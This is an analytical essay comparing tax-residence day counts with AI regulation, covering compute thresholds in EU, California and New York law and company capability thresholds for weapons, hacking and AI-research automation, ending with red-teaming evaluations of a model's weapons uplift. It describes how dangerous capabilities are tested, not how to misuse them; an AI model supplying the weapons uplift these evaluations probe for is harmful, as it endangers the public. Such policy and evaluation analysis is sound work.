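When the consultation opened, Tax Journal's *Residence and domicile consultations* predicted that the ties would undermine the government's attempt to keep disputes out of court, and quoted an expert who found part of the test "ridiculously complicated". A year later the draft legislation ran to 60 pages. The government replied that the test is not complicated for anyone who knows how many days and ties they have, but working out those numbers is the hard part.

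The courts have nonetheless heard few disputes about the statutory residence test. Barnett's *Statutory Residence Test* describes a 2022 tribunal decision, made nine years after the test took effect, as one of the first to consider it. According to Devereux Chambers' *Court of Appeal loosens ‘exceptional circumstances’ test*, that dispute became the first appeal to consider the test when it reached the Court of Appeal in February 2025.

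A fixed day limit can make a person's tax residence depend on a few nights, as it did for a woman who moved from the UK to Ireland on 4 April 2015. During the next tax year she received about £8 million in dividends on shares her husband had transferred to her. Taxation's *Moral obligation can be an exceptional circumstance* (2025) reports that she spent 50 nights in the UK, five more than her limit of 45 days allowed.

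Nobody disputed how many nights the taxpayer had spent in the UK. The statute counts a day if a person is in the UK at midnight, but it excludes nights when exceptional circumstances beyond their control, such as war, natural disaster or sudden illness, stop them from leaving. The taxpayer had come back to help her twin sister, and nobody else could do it. The first tribunal accepted that a moral obligation could keep someone in the country. A higher tribunal disagreed in 2023, but the Court of Appeal sided with the first. ICAEW's *Personal tax* (2025) summarises the court's view as being that her conscience had prevented her from leaving just as much as a broken leg would have. RPC's *Court allows taxpayer's appeal and agrees the "exceptional circumstances" exemption was satisfied* (2025) reports that the test requires considering all the relevant circumstances together.

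That is very close to the evaluation the Supreme Court described in 2011, but it now covers much less. In Gaines-Cooper's case the officials weighed a man's whole way of life over eleven years, while here the courts argued about why a woman had stayed for a few nights. The statute also caps the exception at 60 days a year, whatever the circumstances. Mondaq's *Statutory residence test* describes a later, even smaller case, in which a Mr Parker's flight was cancelled because of a storm. The tribunal held that he didn't have to abandon his checked luggage or try other routes to prove he meant to leave.

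A short list of reported cases is weak evidence that disputes have fallen. Taxpayers can settle with HMRC in private, and the £8 million case took nearly ten years from the tax year at issue to reach the Court of Appeal, so other disputes may not have reached the courts yet. Professional opinion is more mixed than either the government's promises or the early gloom. Tax Adviser's *Statutory residence test* says the reform gave many taxpayers clarity but lists complexities and inconsistencies in the ties. Saffery's *Statutory Resident Test* (2025) welcomes the certainty but warns clients not to underestimate the rules. Both publishers sell tax advice or serve those who do, so they would be expected to find the subject difficult. Still, Spinney had hoped in 2011 for a statute objective enough to make guidance booklets unnecessary, and HMRC was still updating its notes on the test in June 2026.

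The reform probably moved the uncertainty rather than removing it. People with ordinary lives can look up the answer, and so can many people with complicated ones. The doubtful cases now involve words that Parliament could not turn into numbers, such as "home". Under the Schedule, whether a place is stable enough to count as a home depends on "all the circumstances of the case".

### The American count

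The United States relies more heavily on arithmetic. Under the substantial presence test, a foreigner becomes resident for tax purposes if she spends at least 31 days in the country this year and scores at least 183 on a weighted count of three years:

Score = days this year + ⅓ × days last year + ⅙ × days the year before

The IRS's *Substantial presence test* gives the example of someone who spends 120 days in the United States every year. The test counts all of her days in the current year, a third of those in the previous year and a sixth of those in the year before that. Her total is 120 + 40 + 20 = 180, so she is not resident under the test. At 122 days a year, her total would be 122 + 40⅔ + 20⅓ = 183, which meets the threshold, and she would be resident.

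Two hypothetical consultants live in Lisbon with their families and work for the same client in Chicago. One spends 120 days a year in Chicago and the other spends 122 because her return flights leave a little later. No theory of what it means to live somewhere would justify treating them differently, but a fixed day count can do so. It also lets each of them know in advance which side of the threshold she will fall on, and the second can get below it by rebooking a flight.

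The results can be odder when the days vary from year to year. A person who spends 182 days in the country this year, and none in the two years before, scores 182 and fails the test. A person who lived there for two whole years and then left, returning for only 31 days in the third, scores about 213 and passes. The weights are meant to catch people who come back year after year, and they do that well enough, but they also count days from earlier years against someone who really has left.

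American law deals with some of this through the closer-connection exception. A person who meets the test can still be non-resident if she spent fewer than 183 days in the United States in the current year, had her main place of business or regular home in a foreign country for the whole year, and had a closer connection to that country than to the United States. The last condition brings back the old British inquiry, with questions about where her family lives, where she keeps her belongings, where she votes and which country issued her driving licence. She can't use the exception if she has applied for a green card.

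For people who visit for the same number of days each year, this produces three zones. A visitor who stays up to 121 days a year is not resident under the test. From 122 to 182 days, she is resident unless she can show that her life is centred elsewhere, which is close to a rebuttable presumption. From 183 days, she is resident regardless of where her life is centred. Only the middle zone requires a judgement about a visitor's circumstances, and the consultant with 122 days would probably be found non-resident.

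The exception only helps people whom the day count wrongly treats as residents. It gives the tax authority no way to treat someone as a resident if they spend only 120 days a year in the United States, even if their whole life is in Chicago. There can't be many such people, since they would have to spend two thirds of the year elsewhere. The British ties work in both directions, because the more ties a person has, the fewer days it takes to become resident.

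### A broad standard behind simple rules

People who know where a line is can arrange their affairs around it, as Sunstein complained. The Treasury admitted in 2011 that a clearer definition of residence would let people plan short spells of non-residence with more confidence, take a large dividend while abroad and then come home. Economists have measured similar behaviour in taxpayers who cluster just below a notch, a threshold where the tax owed jumps.

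David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) argues that lawmakers write rules for common transactions and accept that they will get some rare ones wrong. Those cases stay rare in most areas of law, but tax advisers look for the ones where the rule gives too low a bill and sell them to clients. Levmore's reply, *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), describes the danger that "the uncommon will become common", so that a small gap in a rule soon becomes an enormous one.

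Lawmakers can back all the rules with one broad standard that lets the authorities disregard an arrangement that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose, instead of closing each gap with another rule. Weisbach favoured the standard. If officials can deal with strange cases as they arise, drafters don't have to foresee them, and the rules everyone else uses can stay short.

Under the midnight count, a rich man could fly into London every morning and out every evening without spending a single "day" in the UK. Parliament blocked this with a further rule. If he has at least three ties, was resident in one of the last three years and makes more than 30 such visits in the tax year, every visit after the 30th counts as a day, except when he is working out whether he has a 90-day tie for the purpose of this same rule. A standard in Weisbach's style would have been a single, much more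 readable sentence, under which HMRC could count any day on which someone left before midnight mainly to avoid the tax. But the man would no longer know how many trips he could make, and neither would a woman who commutes from Paris for reasons unrelated to tax.

The usual objection is that the standard brings back the uncertainty the rules had removed, and there is some support for this in the United States. American courts have long applied anti-abuse doctrines that weigh many facts about a transaction. In *The substantive canons of tax law*, Choi finds that these doctrines have created "inconsistency and confusion", partly because judges disagree about whether to consider the particular statute as well. Choi would keep the doctrines but turn them into presumptions that the text or purpose of a statute can rebut.

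Defenders of Weisbach's view can reply that the uncertainty falls mostly on people who test the limits of the rules. That is fair as long as officials apply the standard only in unusual cases. IR20 shows what happens when they don't. The "distinct break" requirement was a broad standard behind a simple day count, but the booklet hardly mentioned it, and HMRC could apply it to anyone who claimed to have left the UK.

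Levmore describes the safe harbour, a zone where the taxpayer is certain of good treatment, as a way to limit the problem. Under American tax law, for instance, a shareholder whose company buys back her shares can be sure the payment will be taxed as a sale if her share of the votes falls by more than 20% and ends up below half. If it falls by less, she may still get the same treatment, but she has to argue for it. Britain's under-16-day rule works in much the same way.

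Levmore also considers a rule that the government would fix in advance but keep partly secret until the tax year was over. For example, the government might announce that investors will get a lower tax rate if they hold an asset for a required period, and reveal only that the period is between three months and five years. Investors couldn't plan to the exact day, and the government couldn't change the period after seeing what they had done. Anyone who wanted to be sure of the lower rate could hold the asset for five years. Levmore doesn't claim to have shown that such rules would work, and they lack most of the predictability that made fixed lines attractive.

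### Which AI triggers rest on facts like these

Days make a good basis for a test because a taxpayer can count them as they pass and can usually decide how many to spend in the country. The British test again required judgement where one of those conditions failed. Nobody can control a storm or a sister's illness, so the courts had to decide which circumstances were exceptional. And a taxpayer can't count homes until somebody has decided what a home is.

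Training compute meets both conditions fairly well, since a developer can track the total during training and stop just below California's threshold for frontier models. Whether a model's weights have been published is equally clear and entirely the developer's choice, so a trigger tied to publication would be about as predictable as a day count in tax law.

Capability thresholds differ because a developer can't train a model to have exactly as much hacking skill as its framework permits. It has to test the model after training to find out, which took OpenAI weeks with Astra. A score on a fixed benchmark is at least a number, but the developer still learns it only after training. Wording such as "significantly help" leaves a developer roughly as uncertain as "distinct break" left Gaines-Cooper.

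Compute may be predictable in the same way as days, but it is a worse proxy. Time spent in a country is part of what it means to live there, so a taxpayer who leaves earlier to stay below the line does live there less. A developer who uses a better algorithm to stay below a compute threshold may still produce an equally capable model.

The American exception would therefore correct the less worrying error. It exempts people whom the count has wrongly caught, much as the European Union lets a developer argue that a model above its compute threshold poses no systemic risk. To catch a dangerous model below the threshold, a regulator needs something closer to Weisbach's standard, a power to look beyond the compute figure. Developers of small, ordinary models would then want a safe harbour, since they could no longer be sure that staying below the threshold protected them. But a regulator would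 struggle to promise one based on compute alone, because a small model might be dangerous.

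## Training-compute thresholds and the models they misclassify

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the number of parameters it has and the amount of text it learns from. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Two come from running the model, which multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running total. About four more come from working backwards through the model to find how the parameter should change. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is usually accurate enough to show which side of a legal threshold a model falls on.

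The hardware gives another estimate of training compute. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The training run passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 29 days and would pass 10<sup>26</sup> after about 289 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, discusses comparing the two estimates to check the figure a developer declares. A company that rents out the chips could do the hardware calculation without seeing the model.

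### Three models and two lines

The European Union sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10<sup>26</sup>. The formula places three models from 2024 relative to these thresholds as follows.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 70-billion-parameter model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
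| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This is because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the model. Using the total in the formula by mistake would give 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

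Llama 3.1 405B was among the most capable models with published weights when Meta released it in July 2024. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later, used less than a tenth of the training compute, and matched or beat it on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. Llama 3.3, released the same month as DeepSeek-V3, also came close to the 405B model on many tests. The three models had broadly similar ability, but only Llama 3.1 405B was above the European compute threshold.

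The mismatch has since grown. In February 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, which uses 40 billion parameters per token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens in its main run. The formula puts its training compute at 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. GLM-5 is far better at programming than the badly outdated Llama 3.1 405B, yet only the Llama model is above 10<sup>25</sup>, unless later stages of GLM-5's training added nearly half as much compute again. The American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> produces a similar mismatch. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model to pass it was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Grok 3 still counts as a "frontier" model by that measure, while GLM-5 falls short by a factor of about 15.

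GLM-5 is probably a case of under-inclusion, though nobody has shown that it could cause a catastrophe. A regulator who thought Llama 3.1 405B worth examining in 2024 had at least as much reason to examine GLM-5 in 2026. Moving the compute threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold low enough to cover GLM-5 would also cover Llama 3.1 405B, which is older and weaker.

### The law in late 2026

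The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, when Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore capability, but the law presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

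The European Parliament's online timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records that legislators amended the Act in 2026. They did not change this part of it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which is current to 27 July 2026 and marks every amendment, shows none here.

A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once it passes the threshold or learns that it will, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It may then argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

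California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It has no procedure for rebutting that classification or for designating other models. Whoever trains a frontier model must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The heavier duties, including writing and following a frontier safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A developer comes under the law as soon as it starts a training run meant to exceed the threshold. A start-up that slightly adjusts someone else's frontier model is probably not covered, because the definition of a developer depends on how much compute the developer itself has used or plans to use.

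The California legislature anticipated that its law might miss some dangerous models. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

New York's RAISE Act began with a more elaborate definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original version covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train, plus any model distilled from one of these. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, usually to get a smaller model with much of the larger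 one's ability.

The amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause. It also replaced a test based on a company's compute spending with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines a frontier model as California does. A distilled model now seems to count only if its own training uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Both states count the compute used for the original training run and for any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model is normally a new model, and the definition does not include the compute used to train its teacher.

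| | European Union | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Effect of passing it | A presumption about the model's capabilities | The model is a frontier model | The model is a frontier model |
| Can a developer above the line argue its way out? | Yes, exceptionally | No | No |
| Can officials reach a model below the line? | Yes, by designation | No | No |
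| Further test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission | The legislature | The legislature |

Maldonado reports that an Illinois statute and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also use California's definition. New York's change therefore made the states' laws more alike, which companies like because they can do the analysis once. But it also removed the only clause in these laws aimed directly at small models that inherit the abilities of large ones.

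### Why regulators count operations

A regulator who wants dangerous models tested before release has to choose early which ones to test. A developer planning a large training run has to reserve the chips months ahead and knows roughly how much compute the run will use. Benchmark scores, however, require a finished model, and nobody knows how many people will use a model until after its release.

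Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider compute the most suitable measure available for this first selection because it rises with capability and risk and outsiders can check it. (Heim also worked on the European study with the same main title.) *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that every developer needs compute and that very large training runs cost too much for small companies, universities and hobbyists to cross the threshold by accident. If chips like those in the earlier example rent for $2 an hour each, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $139 million.

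Researchers link compute to ability through scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources used in training and a model's errors. As compute, data and parameters grow together, the model gets steadily better at predicting text it has not seen. Its practical abilities also improve, but much less smoothly. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as either right or wrong, which hides gradual progress. Either way, a regulator can be fairly confident that a much larger model will be more capable, but can't tell from its training compute what it will be able to do.

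Like the Frontier Model Forum, Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only to select models for closer examination, not to determine by itself which safeguards a model needs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a two-stage system in which developers test every model above a compute threshold and governments restrict only those that fail. Without a threshold, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and start-ups would suffer most.

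Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, respond to the complaint that any particular number is arbitrary by noting that a speed limit of 65 miles an hour instead of 66 is arbitrary too, yet governments still set speed limits. In the working group's final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and advise lawmakers to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. Critics of compute mostly object to what it measures, which the speed-limit analogy does not address.

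### The case against compute

According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Arnold and Bernardo reply that "bigger is generally better", with some exceptions among specialised models. The models of 2024 suggest that the exceptions aren't limited to specialised models. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model released within months of Llama 3.1 405B, needed less than a tenth of the compute. The correlation is strongest among models built at the same time by similar methods, but a threshold that stays in force for years has to classify models built at different times by different methods.

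In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, policy analyst Dean Ball explained why he expected training compute to become a worse measure over time. American banking law sets stricter rules for banks that hold more capital, which creates some bad incentives, but banks generally want to grow anyway. Compute, by contrast, is a cost, so an AI company that can get the same model with half the compute will do so even if no law mentions compute. A legal threshold adds to that incentive. Ball wrote this in the spring of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3 existed, and he was right on this point.

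He also described a dilemma for lawmakers. If they keep raising the threshold so that it covers only the largest models, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities below it, and the law will do little for safety. If they leave the threshold unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

Defenders have a partial answer to the first half. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a law covering only the largest models can still reveal a dangerous ability when it first appears, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare before it spreads. Transformer limits its defence to risks that have not yet appeared and does not address what to do once an ability is common. The value of the warning depends on how long the delay is and whether anyone uses it. If smaller developers catch up within a year, there is time to fix software flaws and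 improve screening by companies that sell DNA, but little time to build anything new.

In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, want a bright line because they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. They object to basing that line on compute, though they don't propose a better measure. Compute is only one ingredient of a capable model, and better data, better training methods and designs such as mixture of experts can all reduce the number of operations needed, so any compute threshold will be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

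Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would follow the risk more closely, but it would also bring back much of the uncertainty that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn want to avoid. The critics agree that compute is a poor proxy but disagree about what should replace it.

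How much a misclassification matters depends on the duties that apply above the threshold. Maldonado calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" of risk frameworks, audits and reports for harmless models. In California, a small developer above the threshold owes little more than a report with each release and a warning if something goes badly wrong, so wrongly including it imposes little burden. The European duties are heavier and apply at a tenth of the compute, so the objection to over-inclusion is stronger there and the right of rebuttal matters more.

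### How many models the lines catch

The Biden administration first adopted the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. No model on the market had reached the threshold when the order was issued. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

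The European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> is ten times lower and covered more models from the start. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the months after April 2026. Erben and colleagues had recommended using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so on these figures it already covers too many for that purpose.

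All these counts are estimates, because most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use. Erben and colleagues found that among the makers of the new "reasoning" models, only DeepSeek had given details of its training.

Maldonado treats the growing count of models as proof that the line is failing, since its drafters meant it for a handful of systems. That follows if the purpose is to watch the frontier. But if the line is meant to catch every model able to do serious harm, a longer list might just mean that more companies can now build such models, and two hundred dangerous models would need more supervision than five. Judging whether the line has become over-inclusive also requires some evidence about what the listed models can do.

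### Why a fixed line goes wrong in both directions

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports two trends that show the difficulty. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year. Better algorithms also halved the compute needed to reach the same performance about every nine months. The table starts with a frontier model trained on exactly 10<sup>26</sup> operations and projects both trends forward, assuming fourfold annual growth in training compute.

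| Years later | Compute needed to match the original model | Compute used by the newest frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

If the original model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then after three years a regulator who wants to catch every model with that ability has to lower the threshold to 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A regulator who wants to watch only the newest and least understood models has to raise it to 6.4 × 10<sup>27</sup>, about a thousand times the lower threshold. A threshold left at 10<sup>26</sup> misses small models with the dangerous ability and catches models with less than a fiftieth of the compute of the newest ones. Real trends won't be this regular, but the two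 thresholds will diverge as long as algorithms steadily improve and budgets grow.

Arnold and Bernardo expect that a law nobody updates will, by default, stop covering the models it was aimed at. It may become over-inclusive, if models above the line prove safe enough in practice, or under-inclusive, if models below it become more capable. They consider it entirely plausible that a law will end up with both errors. But if the models at 10<sup>26</sup> turn out to be dangerous, the only error left is that the line is too high.

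The thresholds in all three laws exclude inference, the compute a model uses each time it answers a request. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before they reply, and using more compute on a hard question often produces a better answer. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between the main training run and capability has weakened for this and other reasons. Ansari goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier".

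The laws count some of the newer methods. California and New York include reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers use it heavily to teach reasoning. The European total also includes the compute used to generate artificial training data. As developers use more compute in these stages, more models will cross the thresholds for that reason alone.

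A threshold that counted inference compute as well as training compute would mostly measure popularity, because a popular model can use far more compute answering users over its lifetime than its developer used to train it. The total would also keep rising after release, so a developer could no longer know in advance whether the law applied. Counting the compute used for a single answer would be more relevant, but the same model can use very little on one request and a great deal on the next. Arnold and Bernardo note that when two models use the same amount of compute on an answer, the one with more training still tends to do better. Training compute therefore keeps some value as a first filter, even though it now misses more models.

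### Updating the number and looking beyond it

The European Commission has the strongest power to change its threshold. Under Article 51, it "shall" amend the threshold when technological changes, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make this necessary. It can do so by delegated act, without a new statute. Yet Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had pressed for an update and the Commission had not committed to one. Companies that have planned around 10<sup>25</sup> have a fair interest in stability, which may explain some of the hesitation.

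An earlier version of California's bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced this power with an annual report, according to a California Assembly analysis. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until 1 June 2026. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page in the state's California Agency Reports register, lists no report so far. New York's new AI office will include any recommended changes in an annual report from 2028. In both states, the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt a recommended change.

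California's instructions to the department favour a simple threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated that question is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Compute does well on all three criteria. The department must also aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier", which favours a higher threshold. The list does not include how closely the measure follows the risk, although Arnold and Bernardo had urged the working group to add that, along with how hard the measure is to evade. A review on these terms could easily produce a higher threshold that is even less useful for covering small, capable models.

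Lawmakers hesitate to give officials more freedom to update a threshold because they fear sudden changes, an agency that overreaches, or one that lacks the expertise to choose well. Arnold and Bernardo suggest reviews at fixed intervals and a clause that limits what an update may do, for instance by letting it cover only the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. This would give companies some of the predictability of a fixed number, although the state would still need time and expertise for each revision.

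A frontier model can also be defined relative to the best current model, so that nobody has to revise the definition as compute grows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. But a developer can't be sure of its status without knowing what its rivals are about to release, and a model that falls more than a year behind is no longer frontier even if it can still help someone make a weapon.

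A second criterion corrects a particular error only if it is related to that error. The revenue test in California and New York spares small companies the heaviest duties, but it does not indicate whether their models are dangerous. Under New York's abandoned cost test, a 30% fall in the price of computing would have reduced the cost of the $139 million training run to $97 million and taken the model outside the law, even though its capabilities were unchanged. A lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data is better targeted. The 2023 executive order set this threshold at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of its general figure, because a small specialised model might be dangerous in that one field. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a similar split in the US Treasury's current rule on investment in Chinese AI, which bans certain deals at 10<sup>25</sup> operations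 in general and at 10<sup>24</sup> for biological data.

Distillation is harder to handle. New York's original clause would have covered capable small models, but also everything else distilled from a frontier model, including a modest chatbot with hardly any of its teacher's abilities. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that whether distilled models are covered should depend on the type of duty. A developer shouldn't have to file the same paperwork for a large model and five smaller copies, but a rule meant to prevent a particular misuse may need to cover the copies to be effective. New York's law mostly imposes publishing and reporting duties, so dropping the clause did less damage than it would in a law that restricted what models may do.

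The European combination of a presumption and a power of designation can in principle correct both errors, but it is likely to work better for over-inclusion. A company above the line has the test results, a strong reason to submit them and a regulator that must consider them. A company below the line does not have to notify the Commission under these provisions, so officials have to find a dangerous model themselves or rely on their scientific panel to spot it. GLM-5 would be fairly easy to spot, because anyone can download the weights and test it. A small model that its developer offers only to a few business customers could go unnoticed for much longer.

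## Capability thresholds and how a model is found to have crossed one

A compute threshold identifies which models to examine but doesn't specify what to look for in them. Companies specify this in their capability thresholds, and someone then has to decide whether a particular model has the ability described.

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1, a model that only vetted customers can use directly, could replace the rare experts a team would need to design a new biological or chemical weapon. It concluded that the model could not, but held this judgment "with some uncertainty". The company already accepted that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so the model had crossed the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for such weapons.

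### What the written thresholds require

A model crosses the higher threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic specifies some of this in footnotes. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from the best programmes, and could otherwise recruit from perhaps hundreds of specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world where the best AI models date from 2023.

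These details narrow the question a good deal, but they don't settle when a model that helps a team has become a substitute for a specialist. Anthropic thought that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but still placed it below the threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Because the threshold is substitution for a specialist, a model can give a well-funded weapons programme serious help without crossing it.

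Other companies set different thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's latest published thresholds date from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company decided to rewrite its framework because models are now reaching thresholds that it mostly imagined in 2023. The table separates the words that need judgement from the parts somebody could count or check.

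| Ability | Company | Words that need judgement | Parts one could count or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making known biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | "significantly help", "serious potential" | Users have roughly an undergraduate science degree |
| | OpenAI (High) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Users are novices; the comparison is with tools available in 2021 |
| | Google | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The comparison is with a world without generative AI |
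| Making new ones | Anthropic | "functionally substitute", "primary barrier" | The budget, the pool of specialists, the 2023 comparison |
| | OpenAI (Critical) | "highly dangerous" | Or: the model completes the whole engineering cycle with no human help |
| Hacking | Anthropic | No threshold in this policy | |
| | OpenAI (High) | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" | The model automates an attack from start to finish, or the finding and exploiting of flaws |
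| | Google | "sufficient uplift", "high impact" | The comparison is with a world without generative AI |
| Automating AI research | Anthropic | "dramatic acceleration" | Replaces all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or progress runs at twice the earlier rate |
| | OpenAI (High) | "highly performant" | Equals one mid-career assistant for each researcher, compared with 2024 |
| | Google | "substantially accelerating" | Or: the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

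Most of the twelve policies METR compared in 2025 have capability thresholds, but a threshold can be impossible for anyone outside the company to measure. Google's thresholds for weapons and hacking are the extreme case, because they depend on how much extra harm people would cause with the model's help. Applying them literally would mean estimating how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed. This is close to setting a threshold at a level of risk, and the Frontier Model Forum thought risk levels were too hard to estimate.

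If a company compared each new model with the best one already on sale, every model might add only a little help, and none would ever cross the threshold. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021 or 2023, avoids this problem, but it gets harder to use every year because testers need people who work as if recent tools did not exist.

The thresholds for AI research contain the most numbers, but applying them still requires judgment. In Anthropic's worked example, developers normally increase training compute threefold and improve their algorithms threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. The company then has to judge whether automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly caused much of the increase.

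In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model crosses this threshold only if overall progress speeds up. If progress would otherwise have fallen to half its usual speed and AI tools kept it at normal speed, the model would not cross the threshold, even though AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It was easier to apply to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic found was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers.

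### From a threat to a set of tests

Nobody can responsibly ask a team to build a biological weapon to see whether it works, so developers start from a threat model. It describes who might cause the harm, what they lack now, and how an AI model could supply it.

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns attackers who have money and trained staff but lack a world-leading specialist, so the tests look for a specialist's judgement. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, the risk determination rested mostly on red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous abilities. The model failed to show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated technical advice. The evaluation also included automated tests, including one on designing RNA sequences.

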